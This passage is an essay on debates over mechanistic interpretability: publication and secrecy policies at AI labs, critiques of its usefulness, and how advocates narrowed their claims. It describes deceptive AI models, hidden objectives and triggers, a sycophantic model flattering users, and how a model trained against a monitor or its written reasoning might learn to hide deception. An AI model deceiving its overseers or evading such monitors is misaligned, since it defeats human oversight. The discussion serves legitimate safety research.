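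Hobbhahn and Chan's readers also considered whether to release a hypothetical tool that explained every part of a network in terms a person could easily follow. A commenter who favoured publishing thought this was unclear, because the main reason to publish is to speed up interpretability, and such a tool would mean the problem was already solved. This position was compatible with Soares's view that the research should become closed at some point.

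### Conjecture's secrecy rules

Nine months before this exchange, Conjecture had adopted formal rules for handling information that could speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) classifies every project as secret (only named individuals may know about it), private (only certain groups may) or public (anyone may).

The definition of dangerous information is broad. It includes code or theories that help people train networks faster, and even the fact that Conjecture is interested in a technique others have already published, because this might draw attention to the technique.

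The company justified the secret level with some arithmetic. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of keeping every secret, and they act independently, the chance that nothing leaks is pⁿ. For 30 people, roughly the whole company, this gives:

| Chance that each person keeps the secrets | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|
| 99% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% |

By the same formula, five people who are each 95% reliable have a 77% chance of keeping a secret, which is why Conjecture wanted a short written list of names for each project. The calculation also suggests a problem for Soares's network, since a community of several hundred people who share everything would almost certainly leak unless its members were far more than 95% reliable.

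The procedure makes secrecy easy and publication hard:

1. Anyone may ask for a new project to be secret, and the company normally agrees. Technical or conceptual projects that might conceivably improve capabilities should start out secret.
2. To move a project from secret to private, everyone on it has to agree, along with a coordinator who knows about all the company's secrets. The first coordinator was Connor, its chief executive.
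3. To make a private project public, all its members must agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Conjecture was considering asking Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth.

A single member can therefore block publication. Anyone, including senior leaders, who leaks a secret on purpose loses their job, though the company promised to be lenient about honest mistakes.

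Conjecture knew that this would have drawbacks. Its policy says that nearly all ideas are valuable mainly because other people can build on them, so their whole benefit comes from sharing them. In November 2022, Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reported that many people had praised the policy, but no other organisation had publicly adopted one like it and, as far as Conjecture knew, only one had done so privately. Conjecture also regretted polishing its research for too long, and resolved to publish rougher work sooner, except when the information was dangerous. It had found that interpretability researchers knew a great deal from short experiments they had never written up. Most unpublished work may therefore have stayed unpublished because nobody had taken the time to write it up.

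### Case-by-case review at Anthropic

Anthropic chose a less formal approach, at least in public. In response to Anthropic's March 2023 essay, someone asked whether the company should keep more of its interpretability research private, and gave Hyena as an example. Olah replied that the company decided on each release separately, weighing the expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI, and formally reviewed difficult cases. "We don't consider any research area to be blanket safe to publish," he wrote, as quoted in *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?* (2023). He declined to say what Anthropic considered safe to publish, because he did not think a detailed discussion would be responsible.

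This is close to the rule that Hobbhahn and Chan proposed, and it has the same weakness. Outsiders can't tell how Anthropic weighs the two sides or how often it decides against publishing. Outsiders knew even less about other organisations. Relying on memory and hearsay, people answering in that forum thread thought that OpenAI was also holding back capabilities research, apparently without a stated policy, and that MIRI published nothing by default.

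Hobbhahn could soon apply his own advice as director of Apollo Research, which did interpretability research and tested models. In July 2023, Apollo Research (2023) announced that it would practise differential publishing, with three levels much like Conjecture's. New projects start as secret, and whoever wants to share them more widely has to make the case. But the director normally decides after consulting the people who proposed the project, without needing unanimity or outside approval. Apollo also promised to actively try to publish whatever it judged safe. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) reported that differential publishing and the default of secrecy were still in force, and that the organisation removed sensitive details from what it published.

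### What laboratories released afterwards

The largest laboratories moved towards openness. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for studying its open model Gemma 2. It followed in December 2025 with Gemma Scope 2, which covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) believed this to be the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. Making it required storing about 110 petabytes (110 million gigabytes) of data, far more than most independent researchers could afford. The release includes sparse autoencoders and transcoders for the models' layers, including some that span several layers for tracing circuits.

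DeepMind gave a reason close to 1a3orn's argument. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, the team was encouraged by the quality of the research outsiders had done with the first release and wanted to speed that work up. Anthropic gave a similar reason in May 2025, when it released software for making attribution graphs "so that anyone can build on our research" (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). People can use the software on popular open models and explore the graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for sharing interpretability results.

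Something like Soares's network also formed, with researchers sharing work across organisations as he had hoped, but it was public. In August 2025, Neuronpedia's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, presented joint research on circuits by several organisations, along with the code and a set of trained transcoders. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the company Goodfire also hosted a video course on attribution graphs. Anyone could download and use the shared work without promising anything about capabilities.

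These releases are less risky than they may appear, because they apply to models whose weights were already public and so don't expose the companies' most capable systems. Outsiders can't make attribution graphs of Claude, for example, because they don't have its weights. Hobbhahn and Chan's rule would probably have allowed most of the releases, since a dictionary of features for an existing model is of little help in designing a better one. The case for allowing the circuit-tracing software is weaker, because it may help people find new mechanisms useful for designing models.

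Nobody seems to have identified a specific interpretability result that a laboratory withheld because it might advance capabilities. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because Conjecture's policy is that outsiders should not learn how many secret projects exist, and Anthropic has not published a list of papers that failed its review. The clearest case of restraint that Anthropic has described concerned a model, the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research but began releasing only after competitors had narrowed the gap.

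## Whether researchers should have worked on something else

The people who argued about publishing interpretability research mostly agreed that somebody should do it. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, was less sure. He once gave a presentation on interpretability after a talk on the risks of AI, and someone asked him what the point of interpretability was. He took up the question in August 2023 in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

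The essay is mainly about how to use a small number of researchers. Segerie didn't have to show that interpretability was useless. He argued that for almost every goal on Nanda's list, some other method leads there more directly, so time spent on interpretability is time taken from something better. He admitted that he had made some claims too strong on purpose, so that people would argue with him about specific points. These are some of his comparisons:

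| What interpretability was supposed to do | What Segerie suggested instead |
|---|---|
| Predict future systems | Read new research papers and follow designs for AI agents |
| Detect deception | Prompt models, build examples of deception, read models' written reasoning |
| Improve training on human feedback | Train models to reason step by step |
| Help AI companies cooperate | Work on governance and talk to experts |
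| Set norms for releasing models | Test models for dangerous abilities |
| Change the culture of machine learning | Outreach, interviews, standards and benchmarks |

A supporter could reply that interpretability helps with all six. Segerie considered this a weakness, because a project with many goals is rarely the best way to reach any of them. He is right if researchers can divide their time freely among specialised projects. But knowledge of how networks work can serve several goals with little extra work, so a method that is only the second-best for every goal could still be the best overall. Whether this is true of interpretability depends largely on whether it is nearly as useful as the best method for each goal or contributes almost nothing.

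### Predicting future systems

Nanda's example of prediction was induction heads, whose sudden appearance showed that models can gain abilities quickly during training. Segerie replied that researchers could see this from the outside, because they had measured the loss throughout training and tested whether the model could copy random sequences. By looking inside, they learned only that certain heads appeared at the same time. Researchers also found grokking from the outside. In grokking, a network that has memorised its training examples starts to get new ones right much later in training. Researchers noticed this before they took the networks apart, and Segerie asked for counterexamples.

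The theory in the induction-head study correctly implied that a change of architecture would give one-layer models in-context learning. This was a successful prediction about a new design, but a much more limited one than forecasting what the next generation of language models will do.

Segerie's alternatives had no proven record either. He mentioned that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could not spell words in its pictures, and that two months later another system, Imagen, could. He argued that nobody had needed interpretability to find this out. But testing DALL-E 2 would have misled anyone trying to predict what image generators would soon be able to do. The comparison shows that interpretability was not forecasting new systems in 2023, but it does not show whether any other method was forecasting them well.

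### Studying deception from the outside

Segerie guessed that if DeepMind announced it had found deception in a language model, the discovery would probably have come from ordinary prompting. He listed several ways to study the problem without reverse engineering:

- Ask a model related questions and check whether its answers are consistent.
- Build a small deceptive model in the laboratory and study it.
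- Watch for the things deceptive alignment is thought to require: pursuing goals, planning beyond the current task, understanding what the trainers want, and situational awareness.
- Read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

The last of these mattered most to Segerie's plan. He doubted that a network could work out how to take over in the single pass of computation that produces one token. He thought the first human-level systems would have to write their plans down, where people or other models could read them. He put the chance that models would think this openly at about 60%, though Fabien Roger, the researcher who had proposed the hypothesis, put it at 20%. Segerie also wanted developers and regulators to make it more likely, for example by keeping models' reasoning in understandable English.

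Segerie had quoted Hubinger on the difficulty of detecting deception with interpretability, but Hubinger objected that he considered the other methods even harder. He argued that a deceptive model does not have to write out its deception in a form anyone can read. If it did, developers would still have to remove the deception, and training the model not to write it out might only teach the model to hide it. Interpretability, he argued, might let developers select for the right kind of thinking directly.

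This is a good objection to relying on written reasoning. It is a weaker argument for interpretability, because a model trained against an internal measurement may learn to evade that too, as Segerie pointed out elsewhere in the essay.

The two sides were partly talking about different systems. In a public debate that September, published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Segerie cited a non-interpretability method for monitoring whether Cicero, an AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, was lying. Lucius Bushnaq answered that he did not expect such methods to keep working on much smarter AIs, because no predictive theory supported them.

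Segerie was mostly right about the systems that existed. When he reviewed his essay around the end of 2024, the first major audits of deception had come from behavioural work, including a demonstration by Apollo Research that used only prompts. He withdrew the claim that auditing with interpretability was "out of reach" and wrote that auditing without it was currently much simpler. AuditBench's later results were consistent with this narrower claim, since its most successful tool did not use the model's internals.

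### How crowded the field was

Segerie's case for moving people to other work was stronger if too many were already working on interpretability. He gave two figures, both about newcomers. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical hackathons.

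The ARENA figure is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the *ARENA 2.0 Impact Report*, the six-week course taught mechanistic interpretability, so students were choosing a subject they had just studied. The course's organiser objected in the comments that the projects were meant to give students practice in engineering and group work, not to turn them into safety researchers. Students had also spent much of their time around people doing interesting interpretability work. The organiser conceded that the course might have focused too much on interpretability.

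MATS's *Summer 2023* gives a different picture. That year, 60 fellows did research under mentors in the programme. About one-fifth of the projects were on mechanistic interpretability, and about one-third were on evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do. Segerie had noted that the interpretability places at MATS were among the hardest to get. Many newcomers wanted to do this research, but the number of mentors probably limited how many could. His figures are therefore good evidence of what attracted beginners, but not of how the field as a whole spent its time. He was less confident that senior researchers were doing too much interpretability research.

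The effect of discouraging newcomers from interpretability also depends on what they would do instead. The ARENA organiser's alternative was a career in finance, not other safety research. If that is common, discouraging them would keep some out of safety research altogether. But even Richard Ngo, Segerie's most prominent critic, thought the figures showed that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

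### Governance as the alternative

Segerie listed technical projects he thought were better, but he cared more about governance. He pointed out that people understand exactly how nuclear weapons work and are still in danger from them. Many of the catastrophes he worried about don't involve a deceptive AI. He argued that humanity would survive with enough coordination, but that no amount of interpretability could guarantee its survival.

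Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most of these arguments would count against nearly any attempt to build aligned models. He wished Segerie had written an essay against alignment research in general, if that was his view. Segerie largely agreed that this was his view. He thought alignment received most of the money and governance too little, and said he had picked interpretability as a narrower target.

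Ngo complained that Segerie's essay mostly asserted the value of its alternatives to interpretability, and Segerie accepted that he had not yet made the positive case for governance. This admission makes the essay harder to defend. Comparing interpretability with prompting may persuade a researcher to switch to prompting, but it gives no reason to move into policy, which would require evidence that governance work reduces risk.

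### False confidence

Besides the risk of advancing capabilities, Segerie feared that interpretability makes people feel they understand a model when they don't. He said he had greatly overestimated his own understanding after five hours on the mathematics of induction heads. He also listed methods that later studies had found misleading, including saliency maps, feature visualisation and ROME, a technique for editing facts stored in a language model. These cases show that researchers sometimes believe unreliable explanations, but not that anyone dropped a safeguard because of one.

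Better evidence appeared after the essay. In his review, Segerie quoted Casper's account of the reaction to research on sparse autoencoders. According to Casper, a claim spread widely online that interpretability would be solved and models would be safe, and at least one policy memo argued that AI safety advocates were being silly because mechanistic interpretability *had* been solved. Mistakes like these could affect regulation, though two examples don't show how common they are.

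Segerie had less support for his charge that some safety research serves to make the large laboratories' other work look legitimate. He relied on a passage from *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, which gives one person's impression that many alignment researchers mainly wanted the field to seem respectable. Segerie acknowledged that the problem wasn't specific to interpretability.

He also thought interpretability was most useful for outreach. It helped him show students how little anyone knows about what happens inside a model, and he taught it early in his courses because it engaged them more than carefully prepared sessions on risk. The same research can evidently make people too confident or less confident, depending on how someone presents it.

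### Ngo's defence of basic science

Ngo rejected Segerie's approach of judging the research by its foreseeable practical benefits. He wrote that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. He thought people in alignment spent too much effort reasoning backwards from the outcome they wanted and too little following up promising discoveries. He considered interpretability the best available way to understand deep learning, and thought that was reason enough to do it. He added that making AI safe by design, which Segerie wanted, requires knowing what happens inside the network.

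Segerie answered that this argument "proves too much", since it would justify almost any research. Ngo then said he would look for deep problems, fascinating phenomena and quick feedback from reality.

The historical examples are weak evidence, because people remember electricity and astronomy for having succeeded. One commenter compared interpretability to the medieval search for perpetual motion. Another pointed out that understanding why a material superconducts doesn't tell anyone how to manufacture a useful superconductor. If a programme is defended only by its unforeseeable uses, nobody can show that it has failed, because its supporters can always say that the uses will come later.

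Ngo's own criteria are more demanding. They suggest that it would count against the research if it stopped revealing surprising phenomena, if its findings failed when others checked them, or if another approach explained networks better.

Interpretability research was doing well at producing surprising findings in 2023. The network trained on Othello moves had formed an internal picture of the board and used it to choose moves. A commenter explained why several theories of deep learning gave no reason to expect this, including one that treats a very wide network as if its features never change during training. The field had a worse record on checking its explanations, since the standard account of induction heads had done poorly in Redwood's test. Another commenter thought researchers should work on the mathematical theories directly and use interpretability to find where they fail. Ngo doubted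 that such theories could capture much about the real world, which the networks have to model to succeed.

### Applying a stricter test

In the December 2023 dialogue, Shlegeris's condition was that a project have either a practical task or a clear argument for later use. This allows basic research without justifying every project. Ngo's reply, which was weaker than other defenders' arguments, does not meet this condition by itself, because "we can't foresee the uses" applies equally to every unexplored subject.

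Shah saw DeepMind's interpretability research as a bet that it would produce new tools for alignment. For example, two AIs debating a question might be able to challenge each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments. He did not plan the research in detail by working backwards from such uses. But he wanted more work on practical tasks, because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at them. He had also become less excited about tracing more circuits by hand.

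Bushnaq had tried to supply the second half in his debate with Segerie. He called most published interpretability "very, very bad" and compared the field to physics before quantum mechanics had matured. His reason for expecting it to improve went as follows:

1. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. A polynomial with that many coefficients, fitted to text from the internet, would act as a lookup table and fail on anything new.
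2. GPT-3 does well on new text, so it can't be just a lookup table.
3. Its computation must therefore have a much shorter description than the full list of its weights.
4. Researchers can find that description if they stop assuming that neurons are its basic parts. Someone reading the transistors of a laptop would not get far by asking which one belonged to the web browser.

People can test this argument by looking for such descriptions. Its weakness is that a description can be much shorter than the weights and still be enormous. Greenblatt estimated that even a very successful explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages.

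Greenblatt's position was between Segerie's and Ngo's. Segerie's essay had dissuaded him from writing a similar one. But he thought Segerie had wrongly extended doubts about reverse engineering to every method that uses a model's internals. He also thought Segerie had not made clear that a very speculative bet can deserve some resources without a clear theory of impact. He was happy for many researchers never to think about usefulness, provided that some did.

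*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to practical tests. It argues that methods which look inside a model take extra effort but must compete with methods that don't, so the research that survives is whatever outperformed the alternatives, whether or not it produced any understanding. This is a fair warning against judging every project by its score, but it doesn't apply to Shlegeris's condition, which a project can also meet with a good argument.

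### Segerie's review of his own claims

When Segerie went back over the essay, he estimated how likely it was that he had been right about each claim:

| Claim in 2023 | Chance that it was right |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is not a good predictor of future systems | Over 90% |
| A more varied range of research would be better | Over 90% |
| Interpretability creates a false sense of control | 70–90% |
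| Whatever the goal, it is probably better to do without interpretability | 30–70% |
| Auditing for deception with interpretability is out of reach | 30–70% |
| Interpretability could be harmful because it helps capabilities | 10–30% |
| The world is too uncoordinated for researchers to publish it | Under 10% |

He was reviewing his own work and had since co-founded the French Center for AI Safety to pursue the alternatives he recommended, so his concessions are more informative than his endorsements. His most important concession may be that he had been wrong to dismiss the value of simply understanding models better, which was close to Ngo's point.

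Segerie also had to qualify his claim that people could not learn anything new by studying a network's internals. Schut and colleagues (2023) had extracted unfamiliar ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players, who found them useful. He called this very cool, but expected future AI systems to be able to teach people such things directly.

The review did not change his priorities. He was over 90% confident that DeepMind and OpenAI had done more good by publishing safety policies and testing their systems than by doing interpretability research, though he had no measurement of either.

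### A reply to blanket arguments

Dmitry Vaintrob responded to the most general objections to the field in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*. One is that a network could in principle hide deception as if by encryption, so that nobody could find it. Vaintrob accepted this but doubted that training produces such networks. No method can verify every possible program either, yet engineers do verify important programs that people have written.

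Another objection is that a complete explanation of a network would take too much work. Vaintrob replied that a complete explanation may not be necessary. An engineer can tell whether a bridge will stand without tracking the vibrations of its crystals, because the small details affect the large structure only through a few properties such as strain and heat. If networks are organised like this, deception would be one of the large-scale behaviours, and perhaps only a few of those are active at each token. Checking for deception could then take little work.

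He was most sympathetic to the objection that powerful AI will arrive before the methods are ready. He thought it very likely that powerful AI would arrive before even rough tools for tracking deception existed, but he also thought it plausible that modest extensions of existing techniques would be enough.

Vaintrob did not consider any of these stories more than 50% likely. He offered them as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability almost never helps, so they only have to be plausible. But they do not refute Segerie's main argument, because Segerie had also written that *some* people should work on interpretability. Vaintrob said he had not shown that interpretability was more important than governance or behavioural testing.

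### Hendrycks and Hiscott against Potts

Segerie had told researchers to ask themselves what Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, would do. In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended putting fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and planning on the assumption that it will fail.

Critics of interpretability research argued that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. Meteorologists don't track every molecule, and drivers often can't explain why they chose one parking space over another. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough to hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph, would have to be about a billion times smaller. If such a summary existed, the critics argued, nobody would have needed so large a model. Any summary would also leave out unusual cases, which account for much of the danger.

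The point about unusual cases is the stronger one, and it agrees with the earlier worry that a 98% explanation might miss what matters. The demand for a paragraph is too strict. People maintain programs that are too long for anyone to remember, because they can understand the parts separately. Interpretability researchers were trying to find out whether networks have such parts.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also reviewed the field's record and called its returns "roughly nonexistent". In one of their examples, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT and saw a clear pattern. When the researchers used a different set of texts, the neuron seemed to respond to something else.

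Their alternative was representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them. Hendrycks had helped develop it, so he was not neutral. Because representation engineering also works on a model's internals, the essay argues for a different kind of interpretability. Segerie had also become more hopeful about these methods by the time of his review.

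Christopher Potts of Stanford answered the sceptics that August. He had seen neural networks go from a supposed dead end to the centre of AI, and was reluctant to dismiss any field. He argued that networks should be easier to understand than living things, since they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He also gave cases in which analysis had led to better models, going back to 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for examining an image classifier to build a record-breaking one.

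These examples show that interpretability can be useful, but they do not answer Segerie because they are improvements in capability. Potts conceded that he had no success story for safety. His test case was the version of GPT-4o that flattered users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody had found a circuit responsible for it. Potts advised the field to diversify away from AI safety.

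Potts also asked what he would do if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks. In the near term, he would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. But he would invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expected behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rose and models faced more determined adversaries.

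## How advocates answered and narrowed their claims

By 2025 Neel Nanda no longer expected interpretability to prove that a model was honest, though he still led a team working on it at Google DeepMind. Anthropic had grown more ambitious about interpretability over the same period, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now hoped for a high chance of finding a model's problems rather than the guarantees the company had once hoped for.

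The table compares earlier and later statements by advocates. Two of the earlier statements come from *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023. The later ones come from Amodei's April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, and Nanda's July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours.

| Claim | Earlier statement | Later statement | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers can reverse-engineer a whole model | Anthropic, March 2023: "a big, risky bet" | Nanda, July 2025: the ambitious vision "just hasn't worked out very well" | Nanda dropped it, others kept it |
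| An audit can rule out deception | Anthropic, March 2023: may provide "strong guarantees of safety" | Nanda, July 2025: "I no longer think interpretability is going to be able to provide that" | Nanda dropped it, Amodei weakened it |
| The research is useful today | Nanda, December 2023: "not currently useful" outside interpretability | Nanda, July 2025: does "genuinely real-world useful things" | Conceded in 2023, claimed for particular tasks in 2025 |
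| The methods will work on the largest models | Olah, May 2023: possible "if we can solve both superposition and scalability" | Amodei, April 2025: "we've found only a small fraction of what is probably there" | Kept, on condition that machines do most of the work |

On present usefulness there was little to retract, because both Anthropic and Nanda had mostly described benefits that would come later.

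### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic's essay appeared a month after Casper began his sequence, but it is not evidence that the criticism had changed anyone's mind. The company said it was cautious because it did not know how hard AI safety would turn out to be. In its view, existing training methods are nearly enough if safety is easy, and if safety is impossible, Anthropic's job would be to show this and call for a halt. It expected to make progress on the easier of the intermediate problems by improving its training methods. It wrote that "succeeding at mechanistic interpretability seems like our best bet" only for the "medium-hard" cases.

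Interpretability was one of six research areas in Anthropic's essay. For training systems that exceed human abilities, the company thought the most promising approach might be scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. The essay therefore doesn't support a charge that Anthropic was relying entirely on reverse engineering, though it also doesn't show how the company divided its staff or money.

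Anthropic made a bolder claim about deception. It reasoned that if its other research went well, it would produce models that appeared aligned even on very hard tests. Such a model might be safe, or it might only be pretending to be. Telling these cases apart seemed "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability". This claim compares methods, so a low success rate for interpretability doesn't refute it if every other method does worse. Nanda rejected this kind of argument in his May 2025 essay.

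Anthropic also promised to change direction if other work proved more promising. It did not say what evidence would persuade it, so outsiders can't easily check whether it has kept the promise.

### What Nanda conceded in December 2023

Nanda made his main concession as part of his opening position in the December 2023 dialogue, so the arguments that followed can't have caused it. He agreed with Greenblatt that mechanistic interpretability was not yet useful for anything people might want to do with models apart from interpretability itself. He hesitated to call it *very far* from useful, because the future of a young field is so uncertain. The dialogue doesn't show whether earlier critics persuaded him or he reached this view by looking at the results.

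He later expressed pessimism about listing every feature, in reply to Greenblatt's argument that even a 98% explanation might not be enough. But he said he already felt this way, so the argument may only have led him to mention it.

He still thought that understanding the gist of an important mechanism could be enough, and that researchers didn't need a detailed plan worked backward from a safer world. He thought a sense that something was promising, followed by feedback from reality, was a decent reason to pursue it.

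To get such feedback, he proposed studying questions people already asked about real models, such as why they invent facts, why a jailbreak works, or whether their written reasoning is honest. He worked out one project in some detail, on why a model refuses a request:

1. Take Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, and a set of requests it might refuse. Ideally a single token of the answer shows whether it has refused.
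2. Swap activations between runs to find the few components that decide the outcome.
3. Change one word in a request, such as "bomb" to "carrot", and see which components respond most.
4. Train a sparse autoencoder on the most important components, and hope that the features make sense.

He admitted that he couldn't predict the project much beyond this point. Shlegeris said he would be "shocked and very impressed" if any of the first few projects succeeded by his standards. Greenblatt suggested a test that would be hard to pass by luck, in which researchers use their explanation to write requests that look harmless but make the model refuse.

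They also disagreed about partial success. Nanda asked whether an explanation that covered only 20–60% of the behaviour would count as a success if it led someone to a new jailbreak. Greenblatt answered that the jailbreak would be the evidence, and the mediocre explanation would add little. He wanted researchers to compare the result with what they could have learned by just playing with the model. He was willing to support mechanistic interpretability for a while even if it lost such comparisons, much as a government might protect a new industry, as long as people eventually checked which approach had done better.

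### Why Redwood Research stopped

Redwood Research had turned against interpretability research about a year before the dialogue. Shlegeris and Greenblatt gave their account in a podcast Redwood released in January 2026. Redwood had taken up interpretability in late 2021, after Anthropic shared some unpublished work. Shlegeris had wanted to work in the area partly because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, which he now considers a poor reason.

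By late 2022, two projects had gone badly. One was causal scrubbing, which gave low scores to explanations the team had believed. The other was Greenblatt's largely unpublished study of how small language models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He studied this behavior because it accounts for a fairly large part of a model's loss, and he didn't expect it to be especially easy to explain.

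Greenblatt rewrote each model's calculation as a sum. The first terms gave the effect of individual words on the prediction, and later terms adjusted the total in more complicated ways. He found many small rules, including one that gave extra weight to capitalised words. He saw no obvious way to reproduce a model's choices except by training another model.

This experiment tested Casper's complaint about hand-picked tasks, and it turned out as Casper would have expected. It is weaker evidence than a published study because nobody else can check it. It also covered only models with two to four layers, and Greenblatt wasn't sure he had broken them into the right parts.

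In December 2022, during a week's break in a Redwood training course, Shlegeris spent a lot of time wondering whether the research made sense. The team had started listing problems that people could solve only by using a model's internals. Most of these problems had an easier first step that didn't involve an explanation a person could follow.

Casper's sequence began two months later and Segerie's essay came out the following August, so neither can explain the change, but Redwood's results and its own reasoning can. People's memories of their motives are unreliable after three years, but Shlegeris had already blamed the negative results in his January 2024 comment. Redwood's next attempt had a similar outcome. Redwood first tried to detect hidden triggers in a running model with elaborate methods related to causal scrubbing, then found that simple methods did better.

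On the podcast, Shlegeris gave a reason to expect the difficulty to last. Biologists can treat a protein as a unit because its parts are attached to one another and therefore interact far more with each other than with anything else in the cell. He thought neural networks probably contain no such units, so any description simpler than the raw arithmetic will leave a lot out. The recent finding that language model circuits can be sparse even in terms of single neurons is evidence somewhat against this.

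Greenblatt also accused the field of changing its standard for success. He recalled an old post by Hubinger about Olah's views, which described decoding entire models into understandable code, and asked whether people had quietly given up on that goal. The complaint doesn't fit Nanda, who has publicly described his change of mind several times. Greenblatt said that he and Nanda mostly agreed, and that he was more worried that Anthropic might rely on interpretability without anyone working out what that would require.

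### Conjecture's change of direction

Conjecture still had an interpretability team when it published its overview of the field in November 2022. On 25 February 2023, Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* announced a new main line of research. The company wanted to build AI from parts that people understand from the start, so that a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture used "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing why. It accepted that a useful system would need some Magic, but wanted engineers to minimize it and record where it was.

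Conjecture's proposal keeps interpretability's aim of a system that people can understand, but drops the method of training a network first and explaining it afterwards. Conjecture argued that developers of ordinary networks can't tell when a harmless system is about to become dangerous. It expected its own approach to be slower and safer, and withheld the technical details because other companies were racing.

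Conjecture didn't explain in the announcement why it moved away from reverse engineering. The announcement came 16 days after Casper's first post, surely too soon for the post to have caused it. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, gave his own reasons at MIT in March and published a summary in August as *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*. One was that a powerful AI will do much of its thinking outside the network, by using its surroundings and learning as it goes, so anyone studying it would also need to model its environment and how it learns. The other was that companies have a strong incentive to use what they learn to make AI more capable, and little incentive to accept oversight.

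In response to the first point, a reader argued that a powerful AI would do its thinking internally, because moving data in and out is slow. Leahy strongly disagreed but accepted that his own argument depended on this question. Models that write out long chains of reasoning and call other programs have since made Leahy's view look more plausible, though so far much of that external thinking is in plain English, which makes it easier to inspect.

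Leahy gave both reasons after the company had changed course, and neither is a research result. They may have been the original motives, but the record doesn't show whether they were. He called the work of Olah's team brilliant and extremely early, but thought that, on balance, it did more to make companies like Anthropic look safe than to reduce AI risk.

### Amodei's deadline

Two years after its first statement, Anthropic was putting more resources into interpretability. Amodei wanted a "brain scan" for AI that would be highly likely to reveal faults such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. He based his optimism on research results, especially attribution graphs and the auditing game in which several teams found a hidden objective. He also conceded the critics' main point about usefulness, writing that there was "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value".

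Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so the scan might come three to nine years after the systems it is meant to examine. He called this a race, and hoped that limits on selling chips to China would give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability.

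Anthropic's nearer goal, for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, was much less than a guarantee. If a search catches 60% of deceptive models, a clean result is at most 2.5 times as likely from an honest model as from a deceptive one, which would reduce a 20% risk of deception to about 9% at best. The research was also far from complete. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, which is at most about 3% of the billion or more concepts that Amodei thought even a small model might contain.

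### DeepMind's practical tasks

Nanda, by contrast, lowered his hopes, also citing results. He told 80,000 Hours that his early optimism had come partly from his study of modular addition. The algorithm in that small network was so clean that it seemed researchers might come to understand everything important in a model. He still thought it had been right to try, but models had proved too messy. He had once seen a low chance that interpretability would matter enormously, and now saw a high chance that it would matter a moderate amount.

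He also had better examples of interpretability being useful than he did in 2023. In Anthropic's auditing game, a researcher in New York used a sparse autoencoder to find the model's hidden objective before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work.

In December 2025 Nanda's team made the change official in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and he explained it in a talk. The team had spent the first half of 2024 improving how well autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations, and he didn't think he had learned much from it. He learned more once the team asked what autoencoders could do and compared them with simpler methods.

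The team now starts with a goal that would matter for advanced AI, such as stopping a model from noticing that it is being tested, then looks for a similar task on current models that gives a clear result. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should find a task that shows whether they have discovered anything true and useful. If they can't, they try something else.

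This is close to what Casper and Shlegeris had asked for in 2023. Nanda had argued with both of them, so they may well have influenced him. But the reasons he gave were his team's disappointing results and the arrival of models capable enough to show worrying behaviour, which researchers could not have studied two years earlier.

### The case for full understanding

Other researchers kept the original aim. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao noted that a programmer looking for a fault can print a few values at a time and guess at the rest, or use a debugger, which shows everything as the program runs. He wrote that people who use a debugger often discover wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao also argued that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, and that a method is more likely to keep working if people know why it works.

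The second argument applies directly to DeepMind's approach, because success on a task today may not carry over to later systems. But a detailed account of today's networks may not carry over either. The argument favours full understanding only if explanations last longer than techniques, which nobody has shown yet.

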